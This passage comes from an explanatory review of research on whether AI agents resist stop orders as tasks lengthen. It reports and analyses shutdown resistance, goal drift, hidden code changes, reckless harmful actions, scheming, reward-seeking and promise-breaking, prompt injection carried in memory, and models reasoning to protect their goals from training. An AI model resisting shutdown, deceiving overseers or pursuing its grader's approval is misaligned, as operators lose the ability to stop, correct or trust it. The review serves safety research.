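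The researchers cut each recording at ten randomly chosen points, inserted a stop request and asked a model what it would do next. On the two benchmarks, each model continued a recording of its own work. On SWE-chat, all the models continued the same session, which a different model may have produced. Seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings of the request and ten cut points make 63,000 trials. The software blocked any command a model issued after the request, so the trials show only what the model tried to do.

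Each agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature against the operator's key. Agents resisted in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
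| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi account for about nine-tenths of the resistance. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are probably the best of the seven models at long tasks, resisted least. This is some evidence against the view that skill at overcoming obstacles leads to resistance, although the developers of the most capable models may also put the most effort into training them to stop.

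### Early and late in the task

Pooled figures hide a lot here, because individual models moved in opposite directions.

| Trials | First tenth of the recording | Just past halfway | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all models | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 1.6% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, all models | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, Qwen | 21.6% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
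| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | 1.0% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, Kimi | 4.4% | 6.6% | 1.1% |

The payoff example predicts a rise like the one on SWE-bench when only completion is rewarded, and a half-made repair is usually worth nothing. But nearly three quarters of the rise comes from DeepSeek, which went from about five resisting replies in 300 to about 18. Most of the rest comes from Kimi, which went from none to about four. The other five models hardly changed.

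The agents' stated reasons also fit the prediction only partly. Replies in which the agent justified continuing because the work was nearly finished went from zero in the first tenth to 0.24% of all replies in the last tenth, about a quarter of the overall increase. Replies in which the agent issued the next command without giving a reason went from 0.05% to 0.77%, which accounts for most of the increase.

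On Terminal-Bench, resistance peaked near the middle. Early on, many of the resisting replies, most of them from Qwen, called the request suspicious. Such replies fell from 2.8% of all replies in the first tenth to 0.3% in the last. Without them, resistance rises from 1.1% at the start to 3.5% just past halfway, then falls to 1.6% at the end. Neither prediction allows for a peak in the middle, but the example of the half-finished migration does, since stopping midway leaves the company with two inconsistent databases. Another explanation for the decline is that many agents have probably finished by the last few messages and have no more commands to issue.

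On SWE-chat, the pooled rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%, but Biyani and colleagues did not cut these sessions in the first or last 10%, where the two predictions differ most.

DeepSeek was the only model that resisted more in the last stretch than in the first in all three settings, so it was the only one that consistently behaved like an agent working for completion. In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, average resistance rose from 5% in the first half of the recordings to 8% in the second on SWE-bench, and from 16% to 19% on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench difference is small enough to be chance.

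The payoff example would describe these agents poorly even if their resistance rose steeply during a task. An agent that only compared payoffs would ignore every order to stop, since ignoring one takes no effort. These agents registered a stop in over 90% of trials in every setting, so something other than a small stake makes them stop. The size of the stake affects at most the remaining trials.

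### Stated reasons and the signature check

A separate model sorted the resisting replies by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, 39% called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. On SWE-bench, 52% gave no reason. On SWE-chat, 26% put the task first, 21% called the request suspicious, and 19% agreed to stop but then registered a postponement, without asking for time or mentioning unfinished work. These last replies look more like mistakes with the controls than attempts to continue. They made up nearly half of the resisting replies to the plain request "Stop now, please" on SWE-chat, almost all of which came from Qwen.

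The wording of the request gives a better hint that the stake matters. In all three settings, agents resisted least when the notice said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes (0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%). An agent that believes this notice has nothing to gain by finishing. But on SWE-bench and SWE-chat, agents resisted almost as little when a "human overseer" ordered an emergency halt, even though that notice did not mention the value of the work. Clear authority may therefore reduce resistance as much as a lower stake does.

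Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain text that agents could not verify. They report much higher resistance without the check, with Qwen at 47.5% on Terminal-Bench compared with 11.7% with it, and Fable 5 at 23% compared with zero. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the check, because the runs without it count every reply other than an explicit stop as resistance, including empty or garbled ones, while the main runs count only replies that postpone, refuse or issue a command. For both sets of runs on Terminal-Bench, the next table counts every reply that was not a registered stop.

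| Model | With signature check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still stopped more reliably when they could check who was asking. DeepSeek stopped much less reliably, probably because the added protocol gave it more ways to reply in the wrong format. Those replies still matter to an operator because the agent has not stopped.

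Some agents carried on after the check confirmed the order. On SWE-chat, 61% of resisting replies came after a successful check. In one benchmark trial, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished its repair but not yet submitted it. As in the payoff example, nearly all of the value was in the last step.

Suspicion of stop orders is also partly useful, because some orders are false. Qwen resisted more than any other model on Terminal-Bench, but it also obeyed none of the 32 false stop orders that Biyani and colleagues hid in task data. Fable 5 obeyed one. If agents can't check who sent a stop order, those that are harder for outsiders to stop will tend to be harder for their operators to stop too.

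### Whether agents could tell they were in a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which included the blackmail scenario, reported that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real. If agents also resist less when they recognise a shutdown test, the results of such tests understate resistance in ordinary use.

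Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. After the stop request, SWE-bench transcripts averaged 0.95 and Terminal-Bench transcripts 0.98, about the same as known tests in a reference collection (0.97). SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the average for real use in that collection (0.81). These are outside judgments and don't establish what the tested agents recognised.

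If recognizing a test strongly suppressed resistance, SWE-chat should have produced the most resistance. It produced less than Terminal-Bench, although the settings also differ in their interfaces and scoring rules. Recognition could also create a false trend over the course of a task. Late requests in SWE-chat looked less like tests than early ones (scores of 0.74 and 0.85), so agents might have resisted more late in a session just because they had seen more real work, but resistance did not rise there. On SWE-bench, where resistance did rise, these scores hardly changed with position, so recognition probably doesn't explain the rise.

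The method has other limits. It measures position by counting messages in the recording, not hours worked or the share of the job completed. All the tasks were software work, and the agents' goals came from their instructions, so the results don't cover goals a model might have acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

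### Task focus or self-preservation

According to Biyani and colleagues, Schlatter and others (2026) found that some models interfere with their shutdown mechanisms when they have an unfinished task. Researchers disagree about why agents resist shutdown in such tests.

One explanation for resistance to shutdown is that models are confused about which instruction has priority. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined an earlier shutdown test and concluded that the models had conflicting goals and ambiguous instructions about how to rank them. Clearer instructions removed the resistance completely in its experiments, which makes it less likely that the models valued survival for its own sake. The post doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and notes that resistance could return in a modified version of the test or in a few runs out of a very large number.

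Biyani and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Some agents misunderstood the order, reading a budget warning as a reason to hurry, while others verified the order, understood it, and still put their task first. The model that sorted the replies had no category for self-preservation, so a reply that gave only the agent's own survival as its reason would have gone into the leftover group, which held 5% to 12% of resisting replies.

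The dispute matters less than it may seem for the argument about long tasks, which needs only an agent that prefers to finish its task ("task focus"). Evidence against self-preservation removes one reason to expect resistance in a ten-minute job, but not the reason that is supposed to grow with the length of the work. The dispute does affect the remedy. If the cause is an unclear ranking of instructions, operators can fix it by stating the ranking, at least until the agent meets a case that the statement doesn't cover.

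### Habit and goal drift

An agent may also carry on out of habit. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. In one set of runs, an agent's main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it first had to maximise profit for a set number of steps. It then had to notice that this phase was over and return to its main goal.

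Most agents got worse at switching back as the profit phase grew longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares after phases of up to 64 steps, in all 240 runs. Agents were also better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drifted because the text was long or because they were repeating their earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and so contained no examples of pursuing profit, drift was mostly much lower. When they kept the conversation but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion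 were not statistically significant.

Habit could also make agents resist stopping more as a task goes on. By its fiftieth command, an agent has 49 examples in its context of responding to a message with another command. Habit would produce resistance without a stated reason, and most of the rise on SWE-bench was of this kind. The cancellation notice helps distinguish habit from a stake in finishing, because it removes the value of finishing but leaves the habit in place. If habit were the cause, resistance to the notice should still rise as the task goes on. Only a handful of agents resisted it at any position on SWE-bench, too few to show whether it did.

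Newer models drift less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found that none of the recent models drifted meaningfully over 30 steps of pressure from news stories and stakeholders' emails. But when the same models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it. This matters for long tasks because an agent that starts a new session or takes over from another agent often inherits a record of what came before.

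In their most direct test of correction, the experimenters let the agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the standing instructions at the start of its context to make cutting emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched when using extended reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode consistently kept pursuing profit. The experimenters did not announce the change, so these models may have overlooked it rather than rejected it. Either way, an engineer who had updated a migration agent's instructions would be left with an agent pursuing its old goal.

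Models also commonly complied only in part. In other runs, they recognised that their goal had changed and put new money into the right shares, but kept the shares they already held. The equivalent in the migration would be an agent that stops copying tables when told to, but leaves last night's scheduled copying job in place.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also lack corrigibility. An agent that ignores every email urging it to change course will hold to its goal, but it will also ignore an engineer who emails with good reason to redirect it. Their results suggest that an agent can resist drift and still accept correction. GPT-5.1 kept to the goal in its standing instructions in every run when a user's message contradicted it, but changed course at once when the standing instructions changed. This depended on a clear ranking of who may change the goal, so it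 works only as long as the person who needs to make the correction has access to the higher-ranked channel.

### Breakdowns in long runs

The agents described so far have been coherent, but long runs can also end in confusion. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business, placing orders, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time and about 25 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that broke down, and these failures showed no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up.

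In Sonnet's shortest run, it mistakenly believed that its stock had arrived, couldn't fill the machine and decided that the business had failed. It announced the closure, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The agent quit when it should have continued, without anyone asking it to stop. An operator who saw only that it had shut down quickly might have thought it was cooperative.

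The models in that study are old, and current ones do much better at long work. This kind of failure still matters for correction, because an operator has to notice it to stop the run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls it a meltdown, a change from coherent mistakes to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It proposes a detector that measures how unpredictable the agent's recent sequence of tool calls is. This would help an engineer who otherwise has only the agent's own progress reports, because the detector doesn't rely on them.

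Whether long work makes failures more erratic is the subject of a larger study. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The paper uses "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance. Its experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk.

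The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their inconsistency stayed level or grew, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If this is right, it counts against Soares's picture of an agent that works around every obstacle, including people, to reach the same goal.

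Critics dispute how much the result supports. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's framing shifts between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherent". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish its conclusion. The main comparison groups questions by how long models reasoned about them, and longer reasoning usually means a harder question. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, though about as accurate. Question difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it's unclear whether long reasoning makes models inconsistent or whether being unsure makes them both reason longer and vary more.

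The measure has a further problem when applied to stop orders. Suppose an agent ignores a given order in a fraction r of repeated trials, and a tester scores each trial 1 for ignoring the order and 0 for stopping. The average squared error is r, the squared bias is r² and the variance is r(1 − r), so the incoherent share of the error is

r(1 − r) / r = 1 − r

This measure therefore makes any rare behaviour look accidental. An agent that ignores the order four times in 100 scores as 96% incoherent, whether it slipped at random or resisted deliberately whenever it saw a chance. An operator can often fix an inconsistent answer by asking again, but repeating a stop order doesn't undo what the agent did after ignoring the first one.

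### Incidents outside shutdown tests

In a summer 2026 update on autonomous agents, Anthropic described four kinds of failure through case studies. The update covers agents that pursue their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. In one case an agent altered records, and in another an agent hid a code change. Anthropic also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

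Hiding a change is closer to preventing a correction than to disobeying one, because a reviewer can't object to something they never see. Biyani and colleagues' test would not detect hidden changes. The case studies show that such behaviour is possible, but Anthropic chose them as examples that developers can use to build measurements, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens or whether it becomes more likely in longer work.

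Anthropic's assessment of security incidents involving Claude identified two recurring problems: recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic considered these cases more serious than similar behaviour in earlier reports on its models. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a harmful package in a public library of Python software.

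Recklessness fits task focus well, and an agent can be reckless without wanting to stay in operation. In the 2025 study, a model that said it was in a test behaved better, but in these incidents, a model that mistook the real world for a test could do real damage, presumably because it thought nothing was at stake. An agent trained on thousands of artificial exercises may bring that assumption to a real stop order and treat the order as part of the exercise.

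Anthropic's 2025 study reported no evidence of such misalignment in real deployments. The newer findings may be partly due to people searching more closely and agents having wider access. It's unclear from the reported cases whether longer tasks made them more likely, because nobody has compared them with the far larger number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Length in hours and days

None of these experiments varies the length of a task over hours or days and records whether agents still stop when told to. Biyani and colleagues varied where the stop order came in recordings of fairly short work. The SWE-chat sessions had between 8 and 60 tool calls. Backlund and Petersson's runs lasted for hours, but nobody interrupted them.

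Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, come closest to varying task length in a controlled way. They lengthened tasks in four areas, including web browsing and databases, by adding steps that even a perfect agent could not skip. Across more than 3,100 runs, planning mistakes and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the dominant kinds of failure as tasks grew longer. They measured length in steps rather than time, and they studied task failures rather than responses to interruption.

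The gap reflects where researchers have put their effort. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,419 papers from their first search into six categories. Only ten papers fell into the category covering the theory of failure, reliability and the oversight of unattended agents, so they had to run a separate search to find enough.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. An experimenter could give an agent a two-hour migration and a sixty-hour one, and order it to stop with one hour of work left in each. If each hour of work earns the same reward, the agent has the same amount to lose in both, so a higher rate of resistance in the longer job would point to habit, drift or some other effect of the time already spent. Ordering a stop one hour into each job would instead hold the time spent constant while the remaining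 work differs by a factor of 59. The replay method makes this practical, because an experimenter has to record each long run only once and can then cut it at as many points as needed. A replay can't show whether the agent would have acted during those sixty hours to keep the order from arriving, so testing that would need live runs.

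## Whether an agent's aims outlast the task

A sixty-hour migration gives an agent more to lose than a two-hour one only if the agent's aim covers all sixty hours. An agent that works in ten-minute jobs can also have a lot to lose if it pursues a single aim across all of them. The agent could carry that aim forward in the text it saves between jobs, or training could build it into the model.

### How agents carry work forward

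A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. An agent can work for longer than the window allows because the software around the model, called the harness, controls what text the model receives at each step. The harness also runs the model in a loop and calls the tools. Chen and colleagues find that the length of task an agent can finish is often limited more by the harness than by the model.

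The migration agent might keep and update a file of finished tables and known faults. When its context window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarize the work so far, removes the older text and continues from the summary. When a new session starts, the harness gives the model its standing instructions and notes again. Some systems also keep a searchable store of past records and fetch the entries that look most relevant to the current job.

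Chen and colleagues stress that long tasks and long-term memory don't always go together. A support agent that remembers which customers prefer email has long-term memory, even if none of its jobs takes more than a minute. A migration agent might work for three days, through many summaries, and keep nothing afterwards.

They define a task as a desired end state with a way to check that it has been reached. The migration is a task, but keeping the company's data in good order is not. An agent with that job operates persistently, even if each piece of work is short, and it needs memory to connect the pieces.

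### What a carried-over aim adds to the stake

In the earlier example, with a 1% chance each hour that someone stops the agent for good, the expected loss was 0.53 hours of work on a 10-hour job and about 20 hours on a 70-hour job. Now suppose an agent works for seven ten-hour sessions. If each session has its own aim, the agent never expects to lose more than 0.53 hours by leaving its off switch alone. If one aim runs through all seven, it expects at the start to lose about 20. For the same work, disabling the switch would be worth up to 20 hours' effort with the shared aim, compared with about half an hour's with separate aims.

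The seven losses add up to only 3.7 hours because an agent with a separate aim for each session ignores how a stop today would affect tomorrow's session. If all seven sessions share one aim, an agent stopped permanently on the first morning also loses the other six.

Memory can also reduce how much an agent loses when it is stopped. If it can read its notes the next morning and resume, it loses only the rest of that day's work.

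| Arrangement | Expected loss from leaving the switch alone (hours of work) |
|---|---|
| Seven sessions, each with its own aim | 0.5 in each session |
| One aim, and a stop ends only that day's session | 3.7 |
| One aim, and a stop ends the whole project | 20 |
| One standing aim, 70 hours a week for a year, and a stop ends it | about 3,540 |

An agent in the second row has little reason to resist a pause. It would lose much more if an engineer deleted its notes or rewrote the aim in them, because it would then achieve nothing further toward its original aim. Operators of agents with persistent memory should therefore expect the incentive to resist to be strongest when someone changes the goal or erases the notes. Tests that use only stop orders would miss this.

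An agent with memory can also learn how likely it is to be stopped. An agent that starts fresh every morning knows nothing about how often people intervene. From a shared log, it might learn that people permanently shut down four out of ten similar agents within their first ten hours, which works out to a 5% chance per hour. In the worked example, raising the hourly chance from 1% to 5% cut the job length at which preventing a stop becomes worthwhile from 71 hours to 37.

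The calculation gives the size of the incentive if the model treats the aim in its notes as something to protect. Whether it does is an empirical question. A model told to keep the data in good order could do today's share of the work and give no weight to next year's.

### What happens to instructions in memory

Summaries leave things out, and Chen and colleagues note that heavy summarising puts correctness at some risk. Safety instructions seem especially likely to be lost. Suppose an engineer tells the migration agent on the first morning never to delete a table without asking. For two days the agent only copies tables, so the instruction doesn't affect its work, and a model summarising the project could easily leave it out. When the agent starts clearing out the old database on the third day, it may no longer have the instruction.

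If each summary had, to take an invented figure, a 98% chance of preserving the instruction, the instruction would have about an even chance of surviving 35 summaries. Once it is gone, later summaries can't restore it, because the model writes each one from the last. Searchable stores can also miss instructions, since a search for notes about copying customer records may not return a rule about deletion.

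Experiments support parts of this account. Wang and colleagues saw memory failures in longer tasks, which is evidence that agents lose track of constraints over long work. But those failures don't show that summaries were the cause or that safety instructions in particular were lost. Compression also can't explain every lapse, since the breakdowns of Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine agents had no clear link to full working memory.

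The evidence that goals carry over from one stretch of work to the next is more direct, since several models in Menon and colleagues' study continued the drift of the agent they took over from. An agent resuming from its own notes is in much the same position. If Wednesday's session went off course and recorded the new direction as the plan, Thursday's session may follow it without any new pressure to do so.

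The wrong aim can also come from outside. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of how agents fail, that persistent memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. They cite a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attackers hid instructions in text that agents read as part of their work. Roughly a quarter of the attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. GPT-4 is old, and the rate for current models may be quite different. But memory would make each successful attack matter more, because a planted instruction usually loses its effect when the session ends, while an agent that has copied it into its notes will read it again in later sessions as if it were part of its own plan.

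Memory can preserve a correction just as well as a mistake. If an engineer tells an agent without memory to leave the payroll tables alone, somebody has to tell it again the next day. A person who remembers 95% of the time has about a 70% chance of remembering seven mornings in a row. If the engineer instead puts the correction in the standing instructions, which the harness reloads word for word, they have to remember only once.

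Menon and colleagues' test with rewritten standing instructions supports this for the models that switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal, so a reliable record of the correction isn't enough for every model.

It therefore matters who writes the agent's memory. An operator who edits the standing instructions knows what the agent will read later, but a correction kept in the agent's own notes survives only as the agent recorded it.

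### Lasting behaviour that nobody specified

In all these cases, a person, an agent or an attacker put the aim into words. Shkolnikov tested whether purposeful behaviour can arise without a stated aim, by putting a simulated single-celled organism in a virtual dish with a food source and giving its controller no goal or reward. Each controller had an internal clock that ran down twenty times more slowly near the food. When the clock ran out, a mutated copy of one of the surviving controllers took over the same body.

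Over 100 lifetimes, controllers that kept the body near the food became more common. In one setting, where a controller with only twenty parameters had to use its food sensors, the share of time spent near the food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. In an easier setting, selection produced a shortcut that used no sensors, a constant backward push that froze the body's heading and kept it just inside the feeding area. When Shkolnikov reversed the food sensors halfway through a run, a controller that could no longer adapt steered away from the food, while a population that kept changing found a new way to reach it.

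A firm could set up something similar by accident. If it ran hundreds of agents and copied notes into each new agent from those still running, notes that happened to keep agents running would spread. This is a long extrapolation from a toy system, and Shkolnikov did not connect the controller to a language model.

### Goals that reach past the training episode

Reinforcement learning also selects among behaviours, but by reward instead of survival. Training scores a model over a stretch of activity called an episode, and an important question is whether the goals the model learns end with the episode.

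Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the episode as the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about the results of its actions. This may not match an obvious unit such as one conversation or one game, because some training methods can reward effects that carry over from one to the next. A goal that ends with the episode might be to make the software tests pass before the run is over, while a goal that reaches beyond it might be to keep the company's software working for years. A model that has a goal beyond the episode and understands its situation has a possible reason to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change its goal, and then to pursue the goal later. Carlsmith calls a model that does this to gain power a schemer. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce one, given a model sophisticated enough to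 scheme.

One reason to expect an agent's goals to extend beyond the episode is that goals don't naturally come with an end date. A model trained to repair software may develop the goal of keeping the software working, with no time limit. During the episode, it behaves just like a model whose goal is for the software to work only until the run ends, so training can't favour the narrower goal.

Training discourages a goal that outlasts the task when it leads to different actions than a goal limited to the task would. A model that spends an hour preparing for next month scores lower than one that spends the hour on the task. Developers can also create such cases deliberately by offering the model a later gain in exchange for a lower score now, and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model understands how its training works. A model that recognises the offer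 as a test can decline it and keep its goal.

A model that has learned to plan across six months needs only a small change in its goal to plan across a year, whereas one trained on ten-minute exercises would need a very large change. But longer episodes also bring more consequences within the scored period. If a shortcut causes damage in the second month, training can penalise it in a six-month episode, while a one-week episode would end before the damage occurred.

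But a goal doesn't have to outlast the episode to cause trouble. If the episode is a six-month project of 1,040 working hours, a model that cares only about finishing work within it faces the expected loss of about 941 hours calculated earlier. Long episodes can therefore undermine the short-task argument even if models never develop goals that outlast the episode, the kind Carlsmith finds more worrying.

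### Models that learn to please their grader

A model could also learn to care about the reward itself. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader assigns the reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that wants a high reward behaves the same way as one that wants to do the task properly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell whether a model is influenced more by its grader's preferences or by its users'. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents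 reversed the preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the grader's preferences are influencing the model more than the users'. The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a capable model might treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

To check the method, they trained three models, each to please either the users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

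They then applied it to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

Another evaluation tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

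| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke the promise nearly as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. One possible explanation is that it had already assumed from its training that finishing is rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues did not test stop orders, but their result suggests that a model like the late one might stop when it thinks a grader rewards stopping and carry on when it thinks a grader rewards finished work. Such a model could do very well in a shutdown test it recognised, but an operator would learn little from that about what it would do in ordinary use.

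The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and they may not generalise to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, and perhaps that the amount or kind of training matters.

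### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A researcher who wants to predict which traits training will spread can borrow a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form it is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to receive more reinforcement. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include checking what the grader tests for, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the covariance is 0.016 and the average success rate is 0.52, so the share of attempts that include checking rises from 20% to about 23% in one round.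 After ten such rounds, it is about 61%.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality, and a second trait was correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it went with good actions and less common when it went with bad ones. It could not change if no action showed it.

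Unwanted persistence could spread in the same way. If the attempts that push past obstacles also tend to ignore stop orders, ignoring stop orders would become more common even though nobody rewarded it. Penalising it in training would reverse the correlation and make it rarer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine one possible pressure, the variety of the reinforcement learning, and its hypothesis is that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

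An invented example shows why. Suppose training has 100 rounds. A trick that works in only one environment becomes 1.5 times as common, relative to the alternatives, with each round there. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards becomes only 1.2 times as common per round, but it does so in every environment. If all the rounds use one environment, the trick spreads faster. If they are split evenly across ten, the trick grows by a factor of 58 and the habit by a factor of 83 million, so the habit could start out a million times rarer and still overtake the trick.

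The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, but enough variety makes up for a very low starting frequency. The invented example assumes that a habit learned in one environment transfers fully to the others. If it transfers only partly, the general strategy has a smaller advantage.

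The hypothesis is mostly about the variety of training tasks, not their length. A thousand kinds of ten-minute exercise could favour reward-seeking more than a few kinds of month-long project, which fits Christiano's suspicion that broad competence is the better warning sign. The effect of length is still an open question. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose influence on models the organisation wants to study. Longer tasks may at least bring more grading, since Chen and colleagues find that a single score at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps.

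Seeking reward is also only one of the motives that training could favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that would all do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any will arise. The differences between them matter for correction, because a model that wants a high score has nothing to gain after scoring ends, while a model that wants training to preserve its present behaviour has an interest in what happens long afterwards.

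### What a reward-seeker has to lose

A reward-seeking agent's stake can be short-term or long-term, depending on why it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect something else, for example by avoiding modification. Their measure doesn't separate the two, because both models adjust their behaviour to what they expect the grader to reward.

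If a model values approval for its own sake and cares only about the current episode, the most it can lose by being stopped is the score it could still earn before the episode ends. On a ten-minute exercise that is very little, and if the grader rewards stopping on request, the model gains by obeying. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that seizes control of its reward for ten years, but it has that much at stake only because it also values reward after the episode ends.

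An agent whose aims end with the task may still disobey, though. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model pursues a grader's approval, that approval is undefined when there is no grader, so nothing ties the model's behaviour to what its developers intended. A deployed migration agent might carry on past a stop order simply because finishing earned approval in training.

If a model seeks approval to protect another goal, its aims extend as far into the future as that goal does, however short its training episodes were. It would behave well while a grader had power over it and would have no reason to continue afterward.

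An extension of the same method might distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that is guarding against modification. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its scores in some setting are used in further training, and another copy that the company files the scores and never uses them. A model that wants approval should pursue the score in both cases, while one guarding against modification should lose interest in the second. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that wants approval might not regard an unused score as a real reward.

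Some evidence suggests that models consider consequences beyond the current episode. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reviewed transcripts of GLM-5.3 in tests that didn't mention training or future models. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it factored this into its decisions. As far as the model could tell, the goals it was protecting matched what its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with worse goals could protect its goals in the same way.

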